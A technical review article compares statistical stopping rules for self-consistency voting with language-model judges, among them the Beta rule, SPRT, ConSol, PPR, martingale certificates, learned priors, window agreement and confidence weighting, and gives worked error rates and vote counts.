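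De Heide and Grünwald accept this result but point out that it depends on Rouder drawing the unknown quantities from the same prior that he used in the analysis. In practice, researchers often choose a prior because it is conventional or easy to compute. If they then repeat the simulation with the unknown quantity fixed at one value, the stated odds can be wrong, and optional stopping can increase the error. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) states formally that the odds remain accurate under any stopping rule, but only on average over the prior.

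Both sides are therefore right about the Beta rule, because they measure different things. The 3.4% error rate is a Bayesian average over the uniform prior, and it holds despite the repeated checks, while the 12% error rate is for early stops on questions with θ = 0.6. A developer can rely on the average only if the uniform prior reasonably describes the questions the judge will face.

Aggarwal and colleagues chose the uniform prior because it favours no answer, and did not derive it from data. For a pass/fail judge, it implies that θ is between 0.5 and 0.6 on a fifth of questions, and that 25% of votes go against the mode on average. Across Yagubyan's 29 tasks, about 14% of votes went against the majority, which suggests that the prior overstates how inconsistent those votes were and would make the rule more cautious than necessary on average. But the prior could understate inconsistency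 on a set of deliberately close comparisons, and we can't tell from an overall average how many questions are close. Some later methods estimate the prior from earlier questions instead.

Even a carefully built Bayesian model can give misleading percentages. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, which Pilditch attributes to limited data. The simulation did not test early stopping, but it shows why a developer should check a posterior probability against actual outcomes before treating it as an error rate.

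Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce minority stops on close questions. At 0.99, the rule stops before the sixteenth vote only at counts of 6–0, 9–1 or 11–2. Minority stops at θ = 0.6 fall from 4.7% of runs to 0.6%, and they cannot exceed 2.6% at any value of θ. But only 10% of runs at θ = 0.6 now stop early, and 5.7% of those stop on the minority verdict, well above the 1% that the threshold seems to imply. The 2.6% limit depends on the cap of 16 votes. With no cap, the posterior for a nearly even vote would eventually cross any fixed threshold by chance, and the probability of a minority stop would approach one half as θ approached one half.

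## Which rules bound the chance of stopping on the minority verdict?

The Beta rule limits the chance of stopping on the minority verdict only on average over many questions. Other rules limit that chance for each question. They usually need more votes, and how many more depends on how evenly the model's judgements can split on the questions the limit must cover.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

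The oldest of these rules is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The developer chooses two specific hypotheses and, after each vote, calculates how much more probable the votes so far are under one than under the other.

Suppose the pass/fail judge returns "pass" with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4. A "pass" vote is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely under the first hypothesis, and a "fail" vote is 1.5 times as likely under the second. The program starts with a ratio of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for each "pass" and divides it by 1.5 for each "fail". It stops when the ratio reaches an upper threshold A or a lower threshold B, which Wald set at

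A = (1 − β) / α and B = β / (1 − α).

α is the accepted chance of choosing 0.6 when the truth is 0.4, and β is the accepted chance of the opposite mistake. With both at 5%, the thresholds A and B are 19 and 1/19, and their logarithms are 2.94 and −2.94. Each vote moves the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Reaching a threshold therefore requires a lead of at least 7.3 votes, so sampling stops when one verdict leads by eight.

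A rule that depends only on the lead is easy to analyse. The chance of a minority stop is 1 / (1 + (θ / (1 − θ))⁸), where θ is again the probability of the judge's more likely verdict. With no cap, the results are:

| θ | Chance of a minority stop | Average votes |
|---|---|---|
| just above 0.5 | nearly 50% | 64 |
| 0.55 | 16.7% | 53 |
| 0.6 | 3.8% | 37 |
| 0.7 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 0.9 | under 0.001% | 10 |

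Any rule that returns the leading verdict is most likely to stop on the minority verdict when the question is close, because a sequence of votes that ends with the minority ahead becomes less likely as θ rises above one half.

If one of the two hypotheses is exactly right, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer votes on average than Wald's. But those error rates are not guaranteed for questions between 0.4 and 0.6, and the developer cannot know in advance whether a question falls in that range.

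*PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences* (Jain, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows this failure in a simulated network of 1,600 computers, where the faulty ones all returned the same wrong result. The SPRT polled computers in batches until the majority looked settled. Its error target was 0.5%, and it assumed that at most 10% of the computers were faulty. When more than 10% were faulty, the error rate rose above the target.

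### ConSol and the lead of three

Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025) applied the SPRT to self-consistency in *CONSOL*. They objected that the Beta rule does not account for repeated checking. Their method, ConSol, also compares only the top two answers. It tests the hypothesis that the leader's share of their combined probability is 0.5 against the hypothesis that it is 0.5001.

The value 0.5001 was chosen because even a small difference determines which answer is the mode. But with that value, each vote for the leader multiplies the likelihood ratio by only 1.0002. At conventional error rates of α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the upper threshold is 18, and the leader would need to be about 14,500 votes ahead to reach it.

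To make the test affordable, Lee and colleagues raised β to 0.949976, almost exactly 1 − α. They reasoned that an answer without a clear lead is usually wrong anyway, so further votes on it are worth little. The change brings both of Wald's thresholds very close to 1:

- A = 0.050024 / 0.05 ≈ 1.00048;
- B = 0.949976 / 0.95 ≈ 0.99997.

Two votes for the leader raise the ratio to 1.0004 and three raise it to 1.0006, so the test stops at a lead of three. (The paper's worked example multiplies by 1.2 and 0.8, which belong to an alternative of 0.6. A developer who combined those factors with these thresholds would stop after a single vote.)

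ConSol also has a mixture version, which averages the ratio over many possible shares above 0.5 instead of using only 0.5001. Lee and colleagues weighted those shares with a very narrow bell curve centred on 0.5. With their settings, this version also stops at a lead of three.

The 5% error rate does not hold with these settings. Wald's formulas assume that the ratio lands almost exactly on a threshold when it crosses. Here the lower threshold corresponds to trailing by an eighth of a vote, but an answer can only trail by whole votes. If the developer names one answer in advance, sampling ends when that answer is three votes ahead or one behind. When the two answers are equally likely, the named answer has a 25% chance of getting three ahead first, rather than 5%.

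In practice, ConSol also tests whichever answer currently leads, rather than one named in advance. Because that answer is never behind, the ratio cannot reach the lower threshold within the method's cap of 256 votes. Even when two answers are equally likely, ConSol almost always ends by declaring one dominant. On a pass/fail question, it returns the minority verdict 22.9% of the time when θ = 0.6 and 35.4% of the time when θ = 0.55.

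Stopping at a lead of three votes can still be a sensible rule of thumb. At θ = 0.6 it takes about eight votes on average, and its error rate is close to the 21.3% for a full 16-vote majority. Lee and colleagues found its accuracy on reasoning tests comparable to that of 40-vote self-consistency. A developer can adopt the rule to save votes, but it doesn't justify describing a stop as 95% certain.

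Lee and colleagues give an example of how weak the evidence can be when sampling stops. OpenAI's o3-mini, on its low-effort setting, answered a competition geometry problem 63 times before the mixture version stopped. The leading answer had nine votes, and three rivals had six each. The leading answer was correct, but the Beta rule would have given it only a 77% chance of being ahead of any one of those rivals.

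### Turning votes into bets

To limit the chance of stopping on the minority verdict at every θ, a rule needs a bound that holds no matter how many times the votes are checked. Statisticians derive such bounds by treating the votes as a betting game.

A hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on "pass" at even odds before each vote. If the gambler bets a fraction λ of their current money, a "pass" vote multiplies the money by 1 + λ and a "fail" vote multiplies it by 1 − λ. When "pass" is no more likely than "fail", the expected amount after the next vote is never more than the current amount. Mathematicians call a process with this property a supermartingale, or a martingale if the expected amount always equals the current amount.

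In 1939 Jean Ville proved that such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the game lasts. More generally, the chance of ever reaching 1/ε units is at most ε. Reaching 20 units is therefore strong evidence that "pass" is the more likely verdict. Statisticians call the gambler's money at any point an e-value. A rule that stops when the e-value reaches 20 is anytime-valid, because the 5% limit covers every moment at which sampling could stop.

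The size of the bet affects only how fast the evidence builds up. With λ = 0.2, the gambler needs 17 unanimous "pass" votes to reach 20 units. With λ = 0.8, six are enough, but a single "fail" vote loses four fifths of the money. When there are two possible verdicts, the fraction that makes the money grow fastest equals the margin, which the developer does not know. Developers usually solve this by dividing the starting unit among many values of λ and adding up the results. The combined game is still fair or unfavourable, so Ville's limit still applies.

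### The prior-posterior-ratio rule

Jain and colleagues apply this idea to finding a mode, with a method called the prior-posterior ratio (PPR). For two verdicts, it starts from the same uniform prior as the Beta rule and arrives at the same Beta distribution after each vote. The difference is in how the program uses the distribution. The Beta rule takes the area on the wrong side of one half, while PPR takes the height of the curve at one half and stops when it is at most δ, the accepted error rate. After n votes, with k of them against the leader, the height is

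(n + 1) × C(n, k) / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of n. One divided by this height is the money a gambler would have after spreading the starting unit evenly over all possible bets on either verdict, so stopping at a height of 0.05 means stopping at 20 units.

For a unanimous run, the height is (n + 1) / 2ⁿ. It is 0.3125 after four votes, 0.0625 after seven and 0.035 after eight. With δ = 0.05, PPR therefore stops at 8–0, compared with 4–0 for the Beta rule. The difference grows with each dissenting vote:

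| Votes against the leader | ConSol | Beta rule, 0.95 | SPRT, 0.4 against 0.6 | PPR, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3–0 | 4–0 | 8–0 | 8–0 |
| 1 | 4–1 | 6–1 | 9–1 | 11–1 |
| 2 | 5–2 | 8–2 | 10–2 | 14–2 |
| 3 | 6–3 | 9–3 | 11–3 | 16–3 |
| 4 | 7–4 | 11–4 | 12–4 | 18–4 |

As with the Beta rule, the required lead keeps growing as votes come in, and after 100 votes the leader needs 66 of them. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe approximate the lead that certificates of this type require after n votes as √(2n(ln(1/ε) + ½ ln n)), which is about 33 at n = 100.

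The chance of stopping on the minority verdict is at most 5% at every θ. With two verdicts, it is at most 2.5%, because the 5% limit covers false stops in both directions and these are equally likely in the worst case, when θ is one half.

PPR also accounts for the top two answers being chosen from the votes themselves. With K possible answers, Jain and colleagues imagine a separate test for every pair, each with an error rate of δ / (K − 1). The mode is in K − 1 of these tests, so the chance that it ever loses one is at most δ. Sampling stops when one answer has won all its tests, which no other answer can do unless it beats the mode. The program only has to check the leader against the runner-up, since a leader that beats the runner-up also beats every answer below it. With three verdicts and δ = 0.05, each test has an error rate of 0.025, and a unanimous run stops at 9–0.

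This version requires a known K. When new answers can keep appearing, the developer can give each new answer a smaller share of δ, so that the shares never add up to more than δ. Jain and colleagues found that this only slightly increased the number of samples.

PPR needed fewer samples than the other tested rules with the same guarantee. For two outcomes with θ = 0.66 and δ = 0.01, it took about 124 samples on average, while two variants of a rival algorithm took about 469 and 871. In the simulated computer network, PPR's error rate stayed within the target even when more than 10% of the computers were faulty, but the SPRT stopped sooner at every fault rate because it did not have to cover the close cases.

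### Two certificates for language models

Two methods adapt the betting argument to self-consistency. They differ in what they certify and in when they choose the answer to certify.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, propose the Martingale Majority Certificate (MMC), which certifies whichever answer is leading. Before each vote, the program places two bets on the current leader, one against the runner-up and one against all the remaining answers combined. A vote for the leader increases the e-values of both bets. A vote for the runner-up reduces only the first e-value, and a vote for any other answer reduces only the second. Sampling stops when both e-values reach 1/ε. If the cap comes first, the program returns the leader as uncertified, with an estimated upper limit on the chance that it is not the mode.

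Every bet is fair because the program names the leader before it reads the next vote, even though earlier votes determined the name. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's theorem limits false stops when, in every round, the leader is no more likely than its rival. But a real run may not meet this condition, because the true mode may lead for a while and build up a high e-value, which then carries over to a false leader that replaces it.

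With two verdicts, the limit still holds, because every sequence that ends with the minority ahead is less likely when θ is above one half than when it equals one half, and at one half the theorem applies in every round. This argument does not work with three or more answers.

*CITE* avoids the difficulty by certifying one answer chosen before the votes that count as evidence. The developer could take it from a separate pilot sample, as Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe do in their own experiments, but the pilot votes cannot then count towards the certificate. CITE also allows for answers that have not yet appeared. It divides the error rate ε equally among three possible failures, and certifies the chosen answer when two conditions hold:

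- the e-value for the chosen answer against its strongest observed rival is at least 3/ε, which is 60 for ε = 0.05;
- a lower limit on the chosen answer's probability is above an upper limit on the probability of any unseen answer.

The second condition is hard to meet with few votes. After 16 votes with ε = 0.05, the upper limit for an unseen answer is still about 28%. The condition is unnecessary if the judge can return only "pass" or "fail", since no third verdict can appear.

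The two certificates set different standards when there are more than two answers. CITE requires only that the chosen answer is more likely than any other single answer. MMC also requires it to be more likely than all the answers below the runner-up combined. This is stricter, but it does not require a probability above one half. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe do require that in their experiments, because they test the chosen answer against all others combined.

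| What the test certifies | "Pass" 0.45, "fail" 0.40, "unclear" 0.15 | One answer at 0.3, seven at 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Unique mode (CITE) | true of "pass" | true of the first answer |
| Ahead of the runner-up, and of the rest combined (MMC) | true of "pass" | false: 0.3 against 0.6 |
| Absolute majority (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe) | false | false |

For a pass/fail judge, all three standards are the same, because a verdict is the mode exactly when its probability is above one half, and there is only one other verdict to compare it with. The only remaining difference is when the developer picks the candidate verdict. A developer who does not want to pick in advance can test "pass" and "fail" side by side, each at half the error rate.

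The choice of standard matters most for open-ended answers with many rare alternatives. In a simulation designed to resemble a language model's answers, CITE certified the mode in 93% of runs within 512 votes, after an average of about 234 votes. MMC certified it in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 votes. When the simulated target was not the mode, CITE never certified it, and MMC certified a false mode in up to 1.4% of runs, below the 5% limit.

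The gap was much smaller on real data with few possible answers. On ER-REASON, a set of emergency-room decisions, the two methods' certification rates differed by at most 5.4 percentage points. On this dataset, CITE certified at least 98% of the answers from the model Qwen3-30B, after about 12 votes on average. These answers were concentrated on a single choice, so the result is weak evidence about contested decisions.

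### How many votes a guarantee needs

No improvement in the betting scheme can make close questions cheap. Jain and colleagues cite a lower bound that Shah and colleagues proved in 2020. It covers every rule that eventually stops and finds the mode with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the answer probabilities are. For two verdicts, such a rule needs on average at least

ln(1 / 2.4δ) / D

votes, where D = θ ln(2θ) + (1 − θ) ln(2(1 − θ)). D measures how different the judge's votes are from fair coin tosses, and for close questions it is roughly half the squared margin. This puts numbers on the relation that Liu and colleagues prove up to an unspecified constant. With δ = 0.05, the minimum average is:

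| θ | Margin | Minimum average votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 26 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 105 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 423 |

Jain and colleagues prove that the ratio of PPR's average number of votes to this minimum approaches one as δ approaches zero. At more ordinary error rates, PPR still needs more votes than the minimum. For example, at θ = 0.66 and δ = 0.01, the minimum is 72 votes and PPR used 124.

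The SPRT averages 37 votes at θ = 0.6, well below the 105 in the table, but this does not contradict the bound. The SPRT only has to distinguish 0.6 from 0.4, whereas a rule that covers every θ must also distinguish 0.6 from values just below 0.5. A developer willing to treat questions with θ between 0.4 and 0.6 as toss-ups can therefore save nearly two thirds of the votes at θ = 0.6.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan give a similar estimate for MMC. With two verdicts, the number of votes it needs is roughly 2 ln(1/ε) divided by the squared margin. For ε = 0.05, that is about 9 votes at θ = 0.9 and 150 at θ = 0.6. They also tested MMC on 500 competition-style maths problems. With the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and ε = 0.1, it used 9.7 votes on average under a cap of 10, and 74.9 under a cap of 100. Relaxing ε to 0.4 reduced these averages only to 9.2 and 73.1.

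A cap of 16 responses is far below what close questions need, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge for their own rule, BARS. They show that the version with a proven error limit can never certify an answer within the 16 responses they collected per question, so their experiments with language models used a version without a proven limit.

Suppose a pass/fail judge casts at most 16 votes, and the stopping rule must have no more than a 5% chance of confirming a verdict that is not the mode. The best possible test uses all 16 votes and confirms a verdict that receives at least 12, and sometimes one that receives 11. At θ = 0.6, this test confirms the mode in 19.5% of runs, so every rule with the same error limit must leave at least four out of five such questions unconfirmed, either by returning a bare majority or by reporting that the vote is unsettled.

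A small cap also has an advantage. The SPRT guarantees nothing for close questions when it can run for ever, but 16 votes give chance little time to produce a false lead of eight. Counting vote sequences, as for the Beta rule, gives these exact results for stops by the sixteenth vote:

| Rule | θ = 0.6: stops on the mode | θ = 0.6: stops on the minority | Highest minority-stop risk at any θ | θ = 0.9: average votes |
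|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSol (lead of 3) | 69.4% | 20.6% | 43.3% | 3.7 |
| Beta rule, 0.95 | 34.3% | 4.7% | 14.4% | 5.6 |
| Beta rule, 0.985 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 8.4 |
| SPRT (lead of 8) | 19.1% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 10.0 |
| PPR, δ = 0.05 | 3.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.6 |

The last three rules keep the chance of a minority stop below 5% on every question. PPR is far stricter than necessary here, because it also guards against errors at checks beyond the cap, which never happen. With two verdicts and a small fixed cap, a developer can choose a stopping boundary by direct calculation and does not need an anytime-valid certificate.

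Even then, the saving is small. At θ = 0.9, the Beta rule with a threshold of 0.985 averages 8.4 votes, and exact locking averages 8.9 without changing any verdicts (if the mode wins ties). Certificates become more useful as the cap grows, because exact locking always needs at least half the cap in votes. With a cap of 40, locking takes about 22 votes at θ = 0.9, while PPR takes about 13.

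## Do learned priors, agreement windows and confidence scores improve the decision?

The rules so far mostly use the vote counts on a single question. A developer often has more information, such as the votes on earlier questions, the order in which the current votes arrived, or the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Each of these can let voting stop earlier, but only under an assumption that counting votes alone does not require.

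### Priors learned from earlier questions

The Beta rule starts from a uniform prior, which uses no information about how the judge has voted before. In *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, Huang, Ma and Zhou replace that prior with a record of how concentrated the model's answers were on earlier questions. The record contains only the answers' shares by rank, such as 60% for the most common answer, 30% for the next and 10% for the third, so it doesn't show which answer is the most common on a new question.

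Suppose this shape applies to a judge that can return "pass", "fail" or "unclear", and the first four votes are three "pass" and one "fail". The program computes the likelihood of these votes under each of the six ways of matching verdicts to probabilities. If "pass" has probability 0.6 and "fail" has 0.3, the likelihood is 0.6³ × 0.3 = 0.0648. If the two are swapped, it is 0.3³ × 0.6 = 0.0162. "Pass" is the mode in two of the six matchings, and those two account for 81% of the total likelihood. The posterior probability that "pass" is the mode is therefore 0.81, so a rule with a 0.95 threshold draws another vote.

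With K possible answers there are K! matchings. For ten answers that is 3.6 million, too many to check after every vote. Huang, Ma and Zhou therefore keep separate counts for only the top two answers and combine the rest into one.

This works because the decision mostly depends on two matchings. If the leader is the mode, the likeliest matching gives the largest probabilities to the largest counts. If it is not, the likeliest matching swaps the top two answers and leaves the rest alone. The other answers cancel out when we compare the two, which leaves a likelihood ratio of (p₁/p₂)^lead, where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest probabilities. As the accepted error rate δ approaches zero, the average number of votes approaches

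ln(1/δ) / ((p₁ − p₂) × ln(p₁/p₂)).

Huang, Ma and Zhou prove that the exact calculation does no better in this limit. Tracking only the leader's count does worse, because that count doesn't show whether the other votes went to one strong rival or were spread over several weak ones.

For a pass/fail judge with a known θ, the rule is simply to stop when the lead reaches

ln((1 − δ) / δ) / ln(θ / (1 − θ)), rounded up.

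This is the sequential probability ratio test for θ against 1 − θ. When δ is very small, knowing θ reduces the votes needed on close questions to about a quarter of what a rule covering every θ needs.

The same knowledge does harm when it is wrong. The table shows the required lead for δ = 0.05, and what happens with no cap if the developer learned θ from easy questions and the next question has θ = 0.6:

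| Learned θ | Required lead | Minority stops if the learned θ is right | Minority stops if θ is really 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.2% | 30.8% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1.5% | 22.9% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The opposite mistake only wastes votes. A developer who learned θ = 0.6 from hard questions would use about ten votes on a question with θ = 0.9, where stopping at a lead of two would have taken 2.4 on average.

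The developer does not know which past question the new one resembles, so Huang, Ma and Zhou average over all the recorded shapes. Suppose θ was 0.95 on 90% of past questions and 0.6 on the other 10%. After two "pass" votes, the posterior probability that "pass" is the majority verdict is 0.979, and sampling stops. If the first two votes disagree, the hard questions (θ = 0.6) gain weight in the average, and sampling continues until the score reaches at least 4–1. A rule with a single learned θ cannot raise the required lead after a disagreement in this way. But on a hard question the first two votes agree 52% of the time, and in 31% of those cases they agree on the minority verdict.

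### What the learned prior saved

Huang, Ma and Zhou first simulated a question with eight possible answers, whose top two had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. With the true shape of the answer distribution as the prior and a 95% target, the top-two method used 12.4 votes on average, compared with 12.1 for the exact calculation and 24.6 for the Beta rule.

Much of that gap arises because the Beta rule is stricter than its target requires. It returned the mode in 99.5% of runs, against 96.4% for the top-two method. A fairer comparison sets the thresholds so that both succeed 97.8% of the time. The learned prior then used 14.4 votes and the Beta rule 16.7, a saving of about 14% instead of 50%.

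The tests on real questions used a public collection with 40 stored responses per question. Huang, Ma and Zhou treated the frequency of each answer as its true probability and drew new votes from those frequencies. They took the recorded shapes from 70% of the questions and tested on the rest. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with a 95% target:

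| Model | Rule | Average votes | Returned the mode | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Beta | 5.28 | 99.6% | 87.2% |
| | Learned prior | 1.00 | 95.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Beta | 5.10 | 100% | 86.0% |
| | Learned prior | 1.00 | 96.9% | 85.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Beta | 7.55 | 99.6% | 90.4% |
| | Learned prior | 4.58 | 97.4% | 88.6% |

For two of the three models, the rule stopped after one vote on every question. This met the target, because a single vote matched the mode at least 95% of the time on average. It also meant that there was no majority voting, and close questions got no more votes than clear ones.

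Raising the target to 99% brought the success rate of the learned prior close to that of the Beta rule, but the learned prior no longer saved votes. With Qwen-2.5-72B, it used an average of 6.23 votes and returned the mode 99.5% of the time, while the Beta rule used 5.28 and returned it 99.6% of the time. The learned prior did better on the GSM8K maths problems, where it found the mode on every question with an average of 2.95 votes for the same model, compared with 4.58 for the Beta rule.

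A learned prior therefore helps most when nearly all the questions are easy and the new ones resemble those it was learned from. Every test drew both sets of questions from the same benchmark, so none measured how a prior performs when the two sets differ. Huang, Ma and Zhou say the effect of a biased prior remains an open question.

### Stopping when a window agrees

*Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents Early-Stopping Self-Consistency (ESC), which needs no prior or posterior. ESC draws votes in consecutive windows and stops when all the votes in one window agree. If it reaches the cap without such a window, it takes the majority of all the votes.

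For a pass/fail judge and a window of five, the chance of a unanimous window is θ⁵ for the mode and (1 − θ)⁵ for the other verdict. A cap of 16 leaves room for three full windows. If the rule returns the verdict of the unanimous window, the results are:

| | θ = 0.6 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One window is unanimous for the mode | 7.8% | 59.0% |
| One window is unanimous for the minority verdict | 1.0% | 0.001% |
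| Share of unanimous windows that are for the minority verdict | 11.6% | 0.002% |
| Minority stop within three windows | 2.8% | 0.002% |
| Average votes with a cap of 16 | 14.5 | 8.0 |

At θ = 0.6, an early verdict from ESC is about as likely to be the minority one as a verdict from the Beta rule (12%). ESC stops on the minority verdict less often overall because it makes fewer early stops. It also needs more votes on clear questions, averaging 8.0 at θ = 0.9 against 5.6 for the Beta rule.

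A window test is weak because it ignores every vote outside the window. Suppose the first five votes are four "fail" and one "pass", and the next five are all "pass". ESC then stops, although the total is only 6–4 and the Beta posterior is 0.73. If instead each of the first three windows contains four "pass" votes and one "fail", the total is 12–3 and the posterior is 0.989, but ESC continues because no window was unanimous.

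Li and colleagues use a normal approximation to estimate the risk that sampling stops on a window that unanimously gives the minority answer. For a window of eight, their estimate is no more than about 0.2%. For a pass/fail question that is almost a toss-up, the exact risk is 1/2⁸, or about 0.4%, per window. A cap of 64 samples allows eight windows, which raises the overall risk to about 3%.

ESC had little measured effect on benchmark answers. With a window of five and a cap of 40, GPT-4 used 8.0 votes on average on GSM8K and its accuracy did not change. The much weaker Llama-2 7B used 31.2 because its answers rarely agreed. On three of the benchmarks, Li and colleagues also found that ESC returned the same answer as the full vote between 99.1% and 99.96% of the time. One of the three, StrategyQA, resembles pass/fail judging because its questions are yes/no. ESC changed the answer on 0.3%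 to 0.9% of them, depending on the model.

The window size serves the same purpose as the Beta rule's confidence threshold, although Li and colleagues present the lack of a threshold as an advantage. In their method for choosing the window size, the developer draws one window of votes for every question and uses those votes to predict the number of votes and the error for other window sizes and caps. On GSM8K, the predicted number of votes differed from the actual number by 0.3 to 1.4 on average, depending on the model.

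### Weighting votes by confidence

A developer with access to the model's token probabilities can turn them into a confidence score for the whole response. Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025), in *CGES*, treat that score as the probability that the response is correct. Their method tries to find the correct answer rather than the most common one, so it can overrule the majority.

Suppose there are K possible answers and response t has a score of Cₜ. The method, Confidence-Guided Early Stopping (CGES), gives each answer a weight, which is the product of one factor per response:

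- Cₜ, if the response gave that answer;
- (1 − Cₜ) / (K − 1), if it gave another one.

Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives a posterior probability, and sampling stops when the highest one reaches a threshold.

A pass/fail judge might return "pass" twice, each time with a confidence score of 0.7, and then "fail" with a score of 0.95. The weight of "pass" is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0245, and the weight of "fail" is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.0855. "Fail" therefore has a posterior probability of 0.78, although it lost the vote 2–1. If the third vote had been "pass" with a score of 0.95, the posterior probability of "pass" would have been 0.99.

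When every response has the same score, CGES becomes the lead rule from the learned prior, with the score in place of θ. At a threshold of 0.95, CGES then requires a lead of eight votes if the scores are 0.6 and three if they are 0.8, and it stops after one vote if they are 0.97. An overconfident model therefore has the same effect as a prior learned from easy questions.

The harm depends on how often the judge is wrong. Suppose it gives every verdict a score of 0.97, right or wrong, and is wrong 30% of the time on a given question. CGES accepts the first vote, so it is wrong in 30% of runs, whereas the Beta rule with a cap of 16 stops early on the wrong verdict in 1.1%. If the judge is wrong 90% of the time, both rules almost always return the wrong verdict, but CGES does so after one call and the Beta rule after 5.6 on average.

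Aghazadeh and colleagues prove that CGES can still converge on the correct answer when the scores are noisy. For a pass/fail judge, the condition is that the average of ln(C / (1 − C)) has the same sign as the correct verdict's probability minus the wrong verdict's. If the scores are mostly above one half, this normally means that the correct verdict must already be the more likely one. The theorem also assumes that a response's score does not depend on which answer it gives. It therefore offers little support for the most attractive use of CGES, which is to select a correct answer that lost the vote but whose few responses had higher scores. Aghazadeh and colleagues show a real example of this, but it depends on the model being more confident when it is right.

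CGES was tested on five reasoning benchmarks with two models of about seven billion parameters and a cap of 16 calls. The version that used the fewest calls averaged the token probabilities of each response. It used 4.9 calls and was 73.55% accurate, compared with 73.61% for the full vote. However, this result used the lowest threshold at which CGES matched the full vote's accuracy, in the cases where it could match it, and a developer needs the correct answers to find that threshold. With the highest threshold tested, CGES used 7.7 calls and was 73.62% accurate. ESC with a window of four used 9.0 calls and was 73.59% accurate, so CGES still used fewer calls, but its advantage was smaller than the 4.9 figure suggests.

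The scores can also come from a reward model, a separate model trained to rate responses. A reward model with 72 billion parameters raised accuracy on the MATH500 problems from 82.2% to 83.0% with 4.3 calls. Accuracy on the harder AIME24 competition problems fell from 78.9% to 77.8%. This reward model is ten times the size of the model it rates, which Aghazadeh and colleagues consider impractical, but they include it to show what better scores could achieve.

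### Confidence inside the Beta rule

A more cautious design keeps the Beta rule and lets confident responses count for more than one vote. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* does this with a two-stage method called ReASC. The first stage samples one response and accepts it without sampling more if its confidence is high enough. The confidence score comes from the least certain tenth of the passages in the response, because an average over the whole text can hide one uncertain step.

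If the first response falls short, the second stage samples more responses and adds each one's weight to the count for its answer. The weight is max(1, e^(0.7z)), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the response's confidence exceeds the average. A response one standard deviation above average counts as two votes, so two such responses that agree pass the 0.95 threshold, whereas the plain Beta rule needs four agreeing responses.

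Every response counts for at least one vote, and if the scores follow a bell curve, the average weight is about 1.5. The rule would then tend to stop earlier than the Beta rule at the same threshold, even if the scores were unrelated to correctness. Some of the reduction in samples may therefore come from a looser standard of evidence. Comparing it with the Beta rule at a lower threshold would show how much.

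The experiments covered five models with 3 to 27 billion parameters and a cap of 16 responses. On GSM8K with Gemma-3-4B, ReASC reduced computation by 71%, compared with 62.5% for the Beta rule, and accuracy was 92.04% instead of 92.12%. Its first stage accepted 51% of questions after a single response, and 97.8% of the accepted answers were correct. The first stage was much less useful where the model was weak. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH500, it accepted only 7% of questions, and 86% of those answers were correct, below the calibration target of 90%.

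That calibration used 128 questions with known answers. Another version, for developers without such answers, fits two bell curves to the confidence scores of all the test questions and assumes that the curve with the higher average represents correct responses. On MATH500 with Llama-3.2-3B, this version was 53.4% accurate, compared with 55.0% for the Beta rule. According to the paper, systematic overconfidence could undermine the method, and neither version can detect it on an individual question.

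### Reading the probabilities of every verdict

When a judge finishes its reasoning, the model assigns a probability to each verdict, "pass" or "fail". An ordinary vote records only the verdict sampled. In *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead record all the probabilities, which show how close the choice was, such as when "pass" had a probability of 0.6.

ASC-D applies the betting argument behind anytime-valid rules to the model's probabilities for each verdict. When the gambler stakes a fraction λ on "pass", each response multiplies their money by 1 + λ × (probability of "pass" − probability of "fail"). The program averages the gambler's money over many values of λ and stops when the average reaches 1/δ. If there are K verdicts, the average must reach (K − 1)/δ against every rival. The chance of stopping on a verdict that is not the mode is at most δ on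 every question. This guarantee holds even if the probabilities are poor estimates of correctness, because they only describe what the model would return.

The saving depends on whether the verdict is still uncertain when the judge reaches it. Suppose θ is 0.6 and every response ends with a probability of exactly 0.6 for "pass". A gambler who staked everything would multiply their money by 1.2 each time and reach 20 units after 17 responses. With ordinary votes, the asymptotic formula for the best rule with the same guarantee gives about 150 responses. But if the reasoning always settles the verdict, so that the probability of "pass" is near one in 60% of responses and near zero in the rest, the probabilities add nothing to the votes.

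Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested ASC-D on 90 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux with the small model Qwen3-1.7B. It needed 46% to 96% fewer responses than the prior-posterior-ratio rule. However, they had flattened the stored probabilities to obtain close questions, which also makes every response look uncertain and so favours ASC-D. With unaltered probabilities and a cap of 128 responses, ASC-D confirmed the mode in 90.8% of runs with the same model, barely more than the 89.3% for CITE. The advantage was larger with the less consistent Llama-3.2-1B, at 56.6% against 37.5%.

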